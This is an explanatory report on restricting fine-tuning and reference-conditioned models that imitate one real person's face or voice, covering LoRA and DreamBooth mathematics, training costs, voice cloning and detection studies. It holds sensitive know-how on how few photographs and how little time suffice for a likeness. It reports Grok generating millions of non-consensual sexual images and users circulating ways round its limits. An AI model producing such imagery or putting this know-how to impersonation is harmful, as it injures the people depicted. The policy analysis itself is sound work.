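# Restricting cheap fine-tuning that targets one specific real person

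## How a general model is turned into a model of one person

A person-specific model is a general AI model that someone has trained further on material from one identifiable individual, until it reproduces or describes that individual. For example, a stranger might use twenty photographs from a private person's public profile to make new pictures of them in any place, pose or clothing. Good image generators are free to download and already produce convincing faces, rooms and daylight. A short extra round of training on the twenty photographs adds this person's face to what the model can produce. The result is a small file that the stranger can keep, use without limit or pass to other people.

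Similar methods copy a voice from a recording or a style from a file of someone's writing. The practice is already common for images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable image models of identifiable people by the end of 2024, including one of an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. According to the tutorials and model descriptions reviewed in the paper, making such a model takes about twenty images and fifteen minutes on a consumer computer.

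### Base models, and who holds them

The process starts with a general model, called the base model. It is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights. Training sets their values. The model produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous collection of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image model may come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into objects and faces. The experts estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

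Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples. Hawkins and colleagues give the harmless example of a user who trains an image model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The same procedure, applied to twenty photographs of one person, produces a model of that person. The base model's other abilities carry over. For example, the base model can already render faces by candlelight, so the new model can show the person that way even if none of the twenty photographs do.

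Who can do this training depends on who has the weights. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), defines open weights as trained weights that the developer releases "for anyone to download and run". (Lambert uses "open source" only when the training data and code are released too.) With open weights, the stranger can train at home, and the developer neither sees the photographs nor learns that the training took place. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through a website or a programming interface. Some companies still sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the result through the company's service. In that case the company receives the twenty photographs before any training begins, and could ask whose they are.

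The two arrangements also differ in whether a developer can withdraw a faulty model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month, because nobody can reach the copies already on other people's machines. People who use only open weights can still get fairly recent technology, at least in language models, the only kind Raschka (2026) compares. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open weights 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December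 2026.

A stranger may also be able to imitate a person without training a model. In reference conditioning, the user supplies a photograph, recording or text of the person along with the instruction, and the model's weights don't change. For images this usually relies on an encoder, an extra component that turns the reference picture into numbers the generator can use. Some of these systems use a face-recognition model as the encoder, as the survey *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025) notes. The developer has to train the encoder on a large dataset, but only once, and it then works for any face. *SwiftPie* (2026), which presents a fast system of this type, reports that the alternative, training for each person, takes "minutes per subject". That delay matters to a company with millions of users but hardly to a stranger with one target. For anyone who wants to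 restrict the practice, the more important difference is that reference conditioning leaves no person-specific file behind.

### The arithmetic of a LoRA adapter

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new person would need another full copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021), and it has since become the usual way to make person-specific image models. Eighty percent of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found on the largest hosting site carried the LoRA label.

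A layer of a network takes a list of k numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, with d rows and k columns, to produce d new numbers. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, B of size d by r and A of size r by k:

output = Wx + BAx

The product BA has the same size as W, so the correction can change every entry of W. But training adjusts only the r × (d + k) numbers in B and A, where r is the rank, instead of the d × k numbers in W. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, and each entry of the correction is one number from the column times one number from the row. At rank 16, the correction is the sum of sixteen such matrices, and it still cannot set each entry independently.

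FLUX.1, an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is a realistic example of the sizes involved. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, worked out its unpublished design from the public code and found that it represents each piece of text or image as 3,072 numbers. A square matrix of that width has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix trains 16 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 98,304 weights, about 1 percent as many. A full adapter has one such pair of thin matrices for every weight matrix it modifies, so its total is higher, but the proportion stays about the same for matrices of this shape.

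Even a correction this limited can be enough. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a trained model to a narrow task needs only a few kinds of change, and on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested the limits more systematically in *LoRA Without Regret*, which compares adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on two families of language models. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the adapter covered all the layers, but it fell behind when the data held more information than the adapter had room for. These experiments were on text, but twenty photographs are a very small dataset, and the thousands of face adapters in circulation suggest that adapters seldom lack the capacity to learn a face.

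The savings in memory, time and file size differ a good deal. Training fewer weights saves memory because, for each weight it trains, a computer also has to store the latest correction and, with the most common training algorithm, two running averages of earlier corrections. For a model of 7 billion weights, the weights take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the running averages another 56 gigabytes at four bytes each. If an adapter has only 1 percent as many trainable numbers, the running averages shrink to about 0.6 gigabytes, but the model's weights still take 14 gigabytes because the base model has to stay in memory while the adapter trains. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory requirement from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

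The saving in time per example is smaller. In full fine-tuning of an N by N matrix, each example takes about N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to carry the error back to earlier layers and N² to work out the correction to W. LoRA drops the last of these and adds 6Nr for the thin matrices. With N = 3,072 and r = 16, LoRA takes 19.2 million multiplications per example, 68 percent of the 28.3 million in full fine-tuning. This is in line with the "slightly more than ⅔" that Thinking Machines Lab derives for the general case. If a run on one person's photographs ends within minutes, that is mainly because there are so few photographs.

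The largest effect is on file size. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at a low rank, and the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One hundred adapted versions would take 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Small files suit hosted fine-tuning because one server can hold a single base model and many customers' adapters in memory. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026), a paper on adapters for image models, gives compact size as a reason people share and reuse them through public repositories. An adapter works only with its base model, but if that model has open weights, anyone who downloads the adapter can get the model too.

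### Impersonation, profiling and ordinary uses

A model of one person can be used for impersonation or for profiling. Impersonation means producing pictures, speech or text that pass as that person's, such as a photograph of an event that never happened or a phone call in a daughter's voice. Profiling means inferring or predicting facts about the person, their views or their behaviour. For example, a model trained on someone's posts might estimate how they would vote, or whether they have an illness they have never mentioned. Its output need not resemble the person, who may never find out that the model exists. Impersonation usually needs an audience, so it tends to leave evidence that a platform or a court can examine, whereas a single employer or stalker can use a profile in private. A model that imitates someone's prose convincingly may still be wrong about everything they believe.

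Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The technique is the same as for impersonation, but the category fits poorly because the images harm their subject even when nobody is deceived. Labeling a forged nude "AI-generated" therefore does very little for its subject, though the same label may keep a forged political photograph from misleading people.

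The same training has many lawful uses. People make stylised portraits of themselves. An actor may license her voice for an audiobook, and a patient who is losing the ability to speak can record enough beforehand to keep a synthetic voice that sounds like their own. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on placing chosen subjects in new images, lists product pictures, advertising and stories with recurring characters among the everyday applications. A licensed voice differs from a stolen one because the person consented, but the weights do not record consent. An adapter that an actor commissioned of her own face could be nearly identical to one that a stranger made from her publicity photographs. Checking for consent therefore requires evidence from outside the model, such as a signed release or a live recording of the person agreeing.

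### Where a restriction could act

Between the profile page and the finished picture there are six places where someone could intervene.

| Place | What a restriction could do there | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| The person's data | Limit access to photographs, recordings and writings, or alter them so that training on them fails (a protective perturbation) | The person; the sites that display the material |
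| The base model | Leave out certain abilities, or make the weights hard to retrain (a tamper-resistant safeguard) | The developer, before release |
| The training run | Require proof that the person has agreed (a consent check), or forbid the training | The company that sells fine-tuning; lawmakers |
| The resulting file | Forbid making or possessing it, or require a mark that identifies its origin | Lawmakers; the developers of training software |
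| The hosting site | Refuse uploads, remove files, exclude repeat offenders | The site's operator |
| The output | Filter, label or take down pictures, speech and text; punish their use | The operators of models and platforms; courts |

Not every route passes through all six. A customer of hosted fine-tuning relies on a company for the training run and for every use of the model. The stranger with open weights needs no company for either. If the stranger also keeps the file private, no hosting site is involved. Output filters don't help either, because a user who runs a model locally can switch them off. Only the photographs, the base model as its developer released it, and the law remain. Reference conditioning needs neither a training run nor the file it produces, so a rule that covers only fine-tuning would miss it.

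Most of the technical research concerns the base model. Casper and colleagues sort safeguards for open weights into five groups. Four come before full release: selecting the training data, training for resistance to tampering, testing how the model behaves after tampering, and releasing it in stages. The fifth is tracing models once they are in circulation. They acknowledge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful retraining burdensome. They also describe an experiment in which O'Brien's team kept material on biological threats out of a language model's training data. The model could still answer questions on the subject when given a textbook or scientific paper. The problem is harder with faces. A private individual is usually already missing from the base model in any useful sense, and the photographs used for fine-tuning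 supply what is missing. To prevent this by leaving out training data, a developer would have to build an image model that is bad at human faces in general.

Intimate imagery is easier to restrict because a model must be able to depict both a particular person and sexual content. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers filter sexual material more heavily out of the training data. This would weaken a model's ability to depict sexual content without affecting ordinary portraits, though they expect local fine-tuning to restore much of what the filter removes. They put more weight on hosting sites, which could require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person and could ban the small group of users who upload a large share of such models. These measures would not stop someone who trains a model at home and never shares it, but they would stop other people from getting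 a ready-made model without collecting any photographs themselves.

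## Learning a face from a few photographs

A base model can already draw faces. To draw a specific person, it needs only the arrangement of features that makes that person recognisable and a way for the user to ask for that face.

### Tying a face to a word

A written description does not supply that arrangement. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to describe objects in up to 30 words, so that an artist could recreate them. An image generator given these descriptions failed to capture the objects' likeness, and faces are harder to describe than such objects. Fine-tuning avoids the problem by teaching the model a new word whose meaning comes from the photographs.

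*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), the best-known version, gives every photograph of the subject the same caption, such as "a V dog", where V is a rare string of characters that means almost nothing to the model. An ordinary word such as "special" works less well, because the training first has to undo the word's existing associations. The class noun, "dog", lets the model apply what it already knows about dogs to this one. To test how much the noun matters, Ruiz and colleagues used an image-recognition network to score how similar the generated pictures were to real ones. The score was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with no noun. For a person, the caption would be "a V woman" or "a V man".

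Each training step starts with one photograph, x. Software mixes it with random noise ε to produce α_t x + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of photograph and noise at noise level t. The model, whose weights are θ, receives this noisy picture together with the caption in numerical form, c, and returns its estimate of the clean photograph, x̂. The loss is the squared difference between estimate and original:

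L(θ) = E[ w_t ‖x̂_θ(α_t x + σ_t ε, c) − x‖² ]

E is the average over photographs, noise levels and random draws of noise, and w_t sets how much each noise level counts. At each step, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The model learns to link the face to the word mainly from the heavily noised pictures. Suppose α_t is 0.1 and σ_t is 0.995. If photograph and noise start with equal variance, the photograph accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the mixture, and the face is almost invisible. The model can then reduce its error only by relying on the caption. Since the caption is always the same and the photographs always show this person, training adjusts the weights so that the model produces the person's face whenever V appears.

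Training on so few pictures has two side effects. The model tends to repeat the poses in the photographs, and the class noun starts to drift toward the subject, until a request for "a dog" produces this dog. With a person, every bystander in a street scene could end up with the same face. Ruiz and colleagues counter both effects with a prior-preservation term. Before training, the original model generates a set of pictures x_pr from the plain caption "a dog", c_pr. The training then has to reproduce those as well:

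L(θ) = E[ w_t ‖x̂_θ(α_t x + σ_t ε, c) − x‖² + λ w_t′ ‖x̂_θ(α_t′ x_pr + σ_t′ ε′, c_pr) − x_pr‖² ]

The number λ sets the weight of the second term, and the primes mark a separate draw of noise. In a test on 15 subjects, adding the second term reduced the score for how closely ordinary members of the class resembled the specific subject from 0.664 to 0.493. The score for the subject's own likeness fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684. Someone who wants only solo portraits of one target could omit the term.

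### From one vector to a whole model, and back to a small file

The same kind of loss can adjust very different sets of numbers, and the early methods differ mainly in which numbers they adjust. Textual Inversion, the method of Gal and colleagues, leaves the entire model as it is. A text-to-image model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and Textual Inversion searches for one new vector v that makes the frozen model reproduce the photographs:

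v* = argmin_v E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖² ]

Here z_t is a compressed version of the noisy picture, y is a caption containing the new word, and the model estimates the noise instead of the clean picture. The two tasks are equivalent because, if the noisy picture is αx + σε, an estimate ε̂ of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean picture x, with σ/α times the error. The squared errors therefore differ by a factor of σ²/α², so this loss is the DreamBooth loss with a different weight for each noise level.

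A single vector can only point to something the frozen model can already draw. Gal and colleagues saw that their method, Textual Inversion, might help people forge images of private individuals, but they judged that it "does not currently preserve identity to the extent where this is a concern". DreamBooth appeared in the same month, August 2022, and adjusts all of the model's weights. When 72 people compared the two methods on the same base model, they preferred DreamBooth's likeness in 68 percent of cases and Textual Inversion's in 22 percent. The 30 subjects were all objects or pets, so the comparison did not directly test Gal and colleagues' judgment about faces. But that judgment relied on a limit of Textual Inversion that DreamBooth did not have.

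LoRA then removed the need for a full copy of the model for each subject. The loss is the same, and the DreamBooth caption works with an adapter just as it does with full fine-tuning.

The training method has changed little since then, but the base models are different. Research on faces in 2025 mostly used Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight generator from 2023, or FLUX.1. Many newer generators use flow matching, which means they learn to predict the direction that leads from noise to picture. Training them still involves comparing a prediction with a known answer and adjusting the weights. Adapters also work on video generators. For *LoFA*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained 2,630 adapters on an open video model, each for one kind of human movement, such as yoga or dancing. Their experiments with faces used still images, so they do not show how well a video adapter keeps one person's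 face consistent from frame to frame.

### What the training costs

The most commonly quoted requirements for learning a face are twenty images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and fifteen minutes. They come from Hawkins and colleagues, who trained no models and, for ethical reasons, generated no images. They took the number of images from model descriptions on hosting sites and from a user's guide that recommends 20 to 30 for a FLUX adapter, though the descriptions of some of the most popular models give about 200. The memory and time come from claims in a YouTube tutorial. The three numbers therefore summarize what hobbyists tell one another, and the paper does not link them to any measurement of likeness.

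Researchers who ran the training themselves report times of the same order.

| Work | Training run | Time per subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gal and colleagues, 2022 | Textual Inversion, 3–5 images of an object, two data-centre graphics cards | About 2 hours |
| Ruiz and colleagues, 2022 | DreamBooth, 3–5 images of an object or pet, one data-centre card | About 5 minutes |
| Tutorials cited by Hawkins and colleagues, 2025 | LoRA adapter, 20 or more photographs, one 24-gigabyte card | 15 minutes, as advertised |
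| Topal and colleagues, 2025 | Modified LoRA adapter, one photograph, one 48-gigabyte workstation card | About 18 minutes |
| Hao and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary LoRA adapter for one face | 1 hour |

The 18 minutes in *Meta-LoRA* (Topal, Budak and colleagues, 2025) depend on seven days of earlier training, in which the researchers trained a shared part of the adapter on 1,450 other people. Only the remaining part is specific to the new face. Without that preparation, the best of the ordinary adapters they trained for comparison needed about two-thirds more steps, which would take half an hour if each step took equally long. The memory figure is also supported by Ulusan and Kiefer (2025). In *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance*, they ran all their experiments, including DreamBooth training on real people, on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes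 of memory.

Fifteen minutes may not be enough for a good result, but even an hour of training, plus the time to collect the photographs, would take one evening at most. A restriction that only made training several times slower would therefore deter few people.

### How many photographs, and how good a likeness

Researchers usually measure likeness with face-recognition software, which turns each face into a list of numbers. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their lists a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 for unrelated people. Different recognition programs score on different scales, so a 0.55 in one paper can mean a better likeness than a 0.70 in another.

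The scores can mislead even within a single study. Topal and colleagues found that some systems copy the pose and gaze of the photograph they receive. Recognition software is sensitive to pose, so comparing the output with that same photograph inflates the score. They therefore compare each generated picture only with other photographs of the person. Ulusan and Kiefer found that their recognition program could discard failed pictures but could not rank the good ones, because it is insensitive to small differences between similar faces. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026), a study of faster face generation, calls a widely used similarity score imperfect, especially for strongly stylised pictures. A high score is good evidence that software would match the face, but weaker evidence that someone close to the person would recognise it.

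Ulusan and Kiefer asked ten participants for casual portraits taken in different places, without further instructions, and received between 3 and 15 from each. When a model was trained on three or fewer photographs, people who did not know the participant often accepted the results as accurate, while people who did know the participant found them a poor likeness. A few photographs can happen to share the same angle or lighting, and the model has no way to separate these from the face itself. This observation comes from a small group and not from a controlled count, but it matters for judging harm, because three photographs may be enough to deceive an employer or an online audience even if the results would not convince a parent.

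The gains from further photographs shrink quickly. The original DreamBooth experiments tested one to five photographs of a dog and a backpack, and four gave the best results. The dog was a common breed, and two photographs, or sometimes one, were enough. The unusual backpack needed more. Faces are among the most common subjects in image collections, so they probably resemble the dog in this respect. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a study of defences against such copying, uses four photographs per person when it tests methods that require training. The twenty in the hobbyist guides seem to be more than the minimum needed. Deleting most of a public album therefore gives a person little protection if a few clear portraits remain.

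### One photograph and no training

In reference conditioning, the model takes the encoder's output for a photograph r, e = E(r), as an additional input. It estimates the clean picture from the noisy picture, the caption c and e: x̂_θ(α_t x + σ_t ε, c, e). The developer minimises the usual kind of loss over portraits of a great many people, and the model can then generate a picture of someone new in seconds.

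The developer now does the training instead of the user. *HyperLoRA* (2025), a portrait system that needs no training for each new person, took about ten days to train on 16 data-centre cards and used 4.4 million portraits. That is about 3,840 card-hours, roughly as much time as 12,800 personal training runs of 18 minutes each, though the cards differ. This much training would be absurd for one target, but if the system is open to download, no later user has to repeat it.

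More photographs help here too. Ulusan and Kiefer tested InstantID, a published reference-conditioned method, and found that a single photograph heavily influenced the generated face. Four photographs were satisfactory in most cases, and more added little. *HiFi-Portrait* (2025) combines several photographs of a person without training and also reports that likeness improves with more of them.

These systems have characteristic faults. In the comparisons by Topal and colleagues, InstantID reproduced the pose and composition of the reference photograph even when the caption described something else. PuLID, a newer method, scored well on similarity but smoothed away distinctive features. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that PuLID and one other system occasionally left the reference face out of the image.

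Newer work addresses several of these weaknesses. *CopyCat* (2026) adds a small general-purpose adapter to existing reference-conditioned models. The adapter raised their face-similarity scores, although its training included no face-specific supervision. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) edits the numbers that the encoder produces, so a user can change a nose or add freckles and then place the altered person in any number of new scenes. Until recently, wanting the same altered character in many pictures was a good reason to train a model.

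Hao and colleagues' method falls between the two routes. They trained a network that generates the weights of a LoRA adapter directly from a portrait. Generating an adapter took 3.7 seconds, compared with an hour for ordinary training, and the faces scored 0.548 for similarity, compared with 0.488. The ordinary adapters were trained on machine-made portraits, which may have lowered their scores, so the claim of better quality is weaker than the claim of speed. Whatever its quality, the result is an adapter for one identifiable person, made without any training on that person's photographs. It would therefore fall outside a rule against training but within a rule about possessing or sharing the file.

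### Grok

The largest known episode of this kind of abuse involved no person-specific models. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers requests on the social network X, gained a feature for altering images and videos. Users soon realised they could ask it to undress people in photographs. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, puts the number of resulting sexualised images in the millions, mostly of women and girls. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says the source images were ordinary photos people had posted online, and lists celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the targets. According to a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, which Dupré summarises, one teenager's abusers started from yearbook and homecoming pictures.

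Editing a photograph is an especially easy case of reference conditioning. An editing tool can leave the face almost exactly as the camera recorded it and change only the rest, while a system that places a person in a new scene has to rebuild the face from the encoder's numbers. Editing therefore mostly avoids the problem of likeness, on which researchers spend most of their effort. The user needs no graphics card, technical knowledge or collection of photographs, which helps explain how the number of images grew so large within weeks.

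Because Grok runs on xAI's computers, xAI could also restrict it for everyone at once. In January 2026 the company announced technical limits on image generation. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a *Wired* investigation in June found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, and that instructions for evading the limits were circulating publicly. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros in the filing for its stock-market listing.

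The dispute over responsibility has reached the courts. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. In November the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies. According to Dupré, the states allege that the companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) covers the same suits. No court has yet ruled on those allegations, but even a complete ban on person-specific models would not have prevented any of the images that Grok made from a single uploaded photograph.

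### What training still adds

Training a model on a person's face gives only a small advantage in measured likeness over methods that need one photograph and a few seconds. Topal and colleagues gave each method a single photograph of a person and compared the results with that person's other photographs.

| Method | Per-person training | Similarity score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| InstantID, three base models | No | 72.1–75.3 |
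| PuLID, on FLUX.1 | No | 75.7 |
| Ordinary LoRA adapters, on FLUX.1 | Yes | 57.6–76.2 |
| Meta-LoRA, on FLUX.1 | Yes | 77.2 |

The ordinary adapters vary widely because the result depends on the length of the training run and how the researchers prepared the photograph. The best one beats PuLID by less than half a point, and a carelessly trained one does far worse. The test covers only 16 people, and its designers were promoting the method in the last row. It is also hardest on training, because an adapter normally learns from many photographs rather than one. A fair test with twenty photographs for each method might widen the best adapter's lead, although the encoders can also use several photographs.

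People who know the subject may judge likeness differently, since a flattering portrait can be less convincing than an accurate one. Topal and colleagues judged that the trained adapters they designed kept fine, irregular details that PuLID tended to correct. In Ulusan and Kiefer's survey of 97 people, respondents liked InstantID for its polished look and DreamBooth for capturing identity accurately. Training on whole photographs can also capture build, posture or a tattoo on the arm, which InstantID misses because it crops the reference photographs to the face before its encoder reads them.

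PuLID produced rather similar pictures from different random starting points, which keeps the person stable but makes a series look repetitive. Ordinary adapters produced more varied pictures but also absorbed parts of the background. Neither fault would matter to a user who makes fifty pictures and keeps the best one. Variety without loss of identity matters more for a long series of pictures that has to pass as a real person's life, and a well-trained adapter still seems better for that.

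The clearest advantage of training has been control. With InstantID, the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth in a guide image often overrode the caption on where the person appeared and which way they faced. Ulusan and Kiefer found that DreamBooth reached a similar likeness without this rigidity. The ordinary adapters tested by Topal and colleagues scored between 31.5 and 32.0 for how well pictures matched their captions, and PuLID on the same base model scored 31.0. The difference is modest, and the 2026 work on editing an encoder's numbers narrows it further for facial details. Most of these scores come from base models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in the newest systems.

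The two routes can also be combined. Ulusan and Kiefer improved DreamBooth training by adding pictures that InstantID had generated from the participant's photographs. The added pictures make a small collection more useful by varying the pose and setting, but they contain no new information about the real face, so they cannot fully replace missing photographs.

An adapter can still be reused. It condenses twenty or two hundred photographs into one file, and anyone who downloads it can make new pictures of the person without seeing the originals. Thousands of people can then use one person's work in collecting and selecting the photographs. A single portrait is even easier to share, and with a downloadable encoder it can now serve much the same purpose. But it shows only what one camera recorded at one moment, whereas an adapter draws on all the photographs its maker gathered.

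## Copying a voice from a short recording

Voice cloning relies less on training for each person than image generation does. It usually uses a text-to-speech model, which turns written words into spoken audio. To make the model speak as a particular person, a user can either retrain it on that person's recordings or give it a short clip without retraining. Three seconds of speech can now be enough for the second method.

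### Adapting the model or describing the speaker

Arık, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared both approaches in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018). They started from a model trained on many voices. It takes a text t and a speaker vector e, a short list of numbers that describes a voice, and produces audio f(t; W, e). All speakers share the weights W, but each has their own e. The loss L measures how far the output is from a real recording a of the same text.

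In speaker adaptation, training continues on the new person's recordings and their transcripts. It can adjust only the vector, with the weights fixed at their trained values Ŵ, or it can adjust everything:

vector only: min_e E[ L(f(t; Ŵ, e), a) ]

whole model: min_{W,e} E[ L(f(t; W, e), a) ]

Training only the vector resembles Textual Inversion for images, and training the whole model resembles DreamBooth.

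In speaker encoding, a separate network g computes the vector directly from a set of recordings A, so that e = g(A; Θ), where Θ stands for the network's own weights. When Arık and colleagues trained this encoder together with the speech model, it drifted towards an average voice. They therefore trained it separately, to reproduce the vectors ê_s that the speech model had already learned for its own speakers s:

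min_Θ E[ |g(A_s; Θ) − ê_s| ]

The finished encoder works without a transcript or any training on the new person. Listeners rated on a four-point scale how similar the clones were to the real speakers. Two real recordings of the same person averaged 3.91, and recordings of different people averaged 1.52.

| Method | Time to clone a voice | Numbers stored per speaker | Similarity, 1 recording | Similarity, 10 recordings |
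|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the vector only | About 8 hours | 128 | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Train the whole model | 0.5–5 minutes | About 25 million | 2.59 | 3.16 |
| Compute the vector with an encoder | 1.5–3.5 seconds | 512 | 2.48 | 2.85 |

With one recording, the three methods performed similarly. With ten, training the whole model worked modestly better than the other two methods, but every clone was still much worse than a real recording.

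### From twenty hours to three seconds

According to Arık and colleagues, in 2017 a model built from scratch for a single voice needed about 20 hours of that person's speech. A model that learned 108 voices together needed about 20 minutes from each person. The next large reduction in the amount of speech needed from each person came from training on far more speech by other people.

VALL-E, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, learned from 60,000 hours of English by more than 7,000 speakers. It could then imitate a new voice from three seconds of audio. VALL-E treats speech much as a language model treats text. An audio compressor turns each second of sound into 75 frames of eight codes, and each code has 1,024 possible values. Three seconds therefore become 1,800 codes, or about 2.25 kilobytes. Given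 the codes of the clip, C̃, and the sounds of the clip's transcript and the new text, x, the model predicts the codes C of the new speech:

p(C | x, C̃) = p(c_1 | x, c̃_1) × ∏_{j=2}^{8} p(c_j | c_1, …, c_{j−1}, x, C̃)

Here c_1 is the sequence of coarsest codes, which carry most of the speaker's identity, and c̃_1 is the corresponding sequence for the clip. The model predicts c_1 one code at a time, as a continuation of the clip, and then fills in the seven finer sequences. A recording normally continues in the same voice, so the most probable continuation keeps the clip's voice, along with its emotion and the echo of the room. The successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), reached what its developers called human parity.

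Current systems copy a voice using a speaker vector computed from the recording, the recording itself as an example to continue, or both. The Chinese company MiniMax compared these options in *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), on about 1,000 English samples. With the vector alone, the clones scored 0.692 for similarity, using the same kind of cosine as for faces, and speech-recognition software got 1.65 percent of the words wrong. Adding the recording and its transcript as an example raised similarity to 0.738 and errors to 1.90 percent. A second real recording of the same speaker scored 0.730. The clones probably scored higher because they also copied the delivery and background of the original recording.

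Open-weight models have reached the same level. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team that was trained on more than 5 million hours of speech and can clone a voice from a three-second recording. In each of ten languages, at least one version scored higher for similarity to the original voice than the commercial systems of MiniMax and ElevenLabs. The best English scores were 0.829 for Qwen, 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model that also clones voices without training on the speaker, and runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Its developer, Zyphra, released the weights and training code in November 2026.

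A developer cannot reliably prevent voice cloning by releasing a model without it, because others can add it later. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a generator of video and sound that originally offered no control over who was speaking. Researchers added one layer and trained the model further for a comparatively short time, after which it could copy a voice from a short recording. In a test with 30 speakers, three voice-recognition networks rated its clones as more similar to the real speakers than those of five dedicated speech systems.

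### Whether people can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether such clones deceive listeners. They cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service, using each person's answers to two prompts. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for 83.3 percent of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100 percent for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1 percent for two different people whom software had matched for similar voices.

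Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Longer clips and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7 percent for scripted clips and 76.7 percent for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest that someone who receives a suspicious call should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. This advice suits a live call better than a recorded message, and a fraudster can keep either one short.

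Listeners did even worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cloned 40 speakers with the same ElevenLabs service, this time from about four minutes of recordings each, and played single sentences to 50 British listeners. The listeners called 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices human. A standard measure of the ability to tell two categories apart is

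d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real voices that a listener calls human, F is the share of clones that the listener calls human, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell them apart. The average was 0.10, not reliably different from 0. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 new listeners and added AI voices that were not based on any real person, the shares were 70 percent for clones and 72 percent for real voices. Only 39 percent of the invented voices passed as human. Copying a real person seems to make an artificial voice more believable in general.

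The same formula gives a d′ of about 0.7 for the average scores of Barrington and colleagues. How the recordings were prepared may explain part of the difference. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned speech, and regenerated clones with obvious faults. These steps took away some natural clues, but a fraudster can also discard bad attempts.

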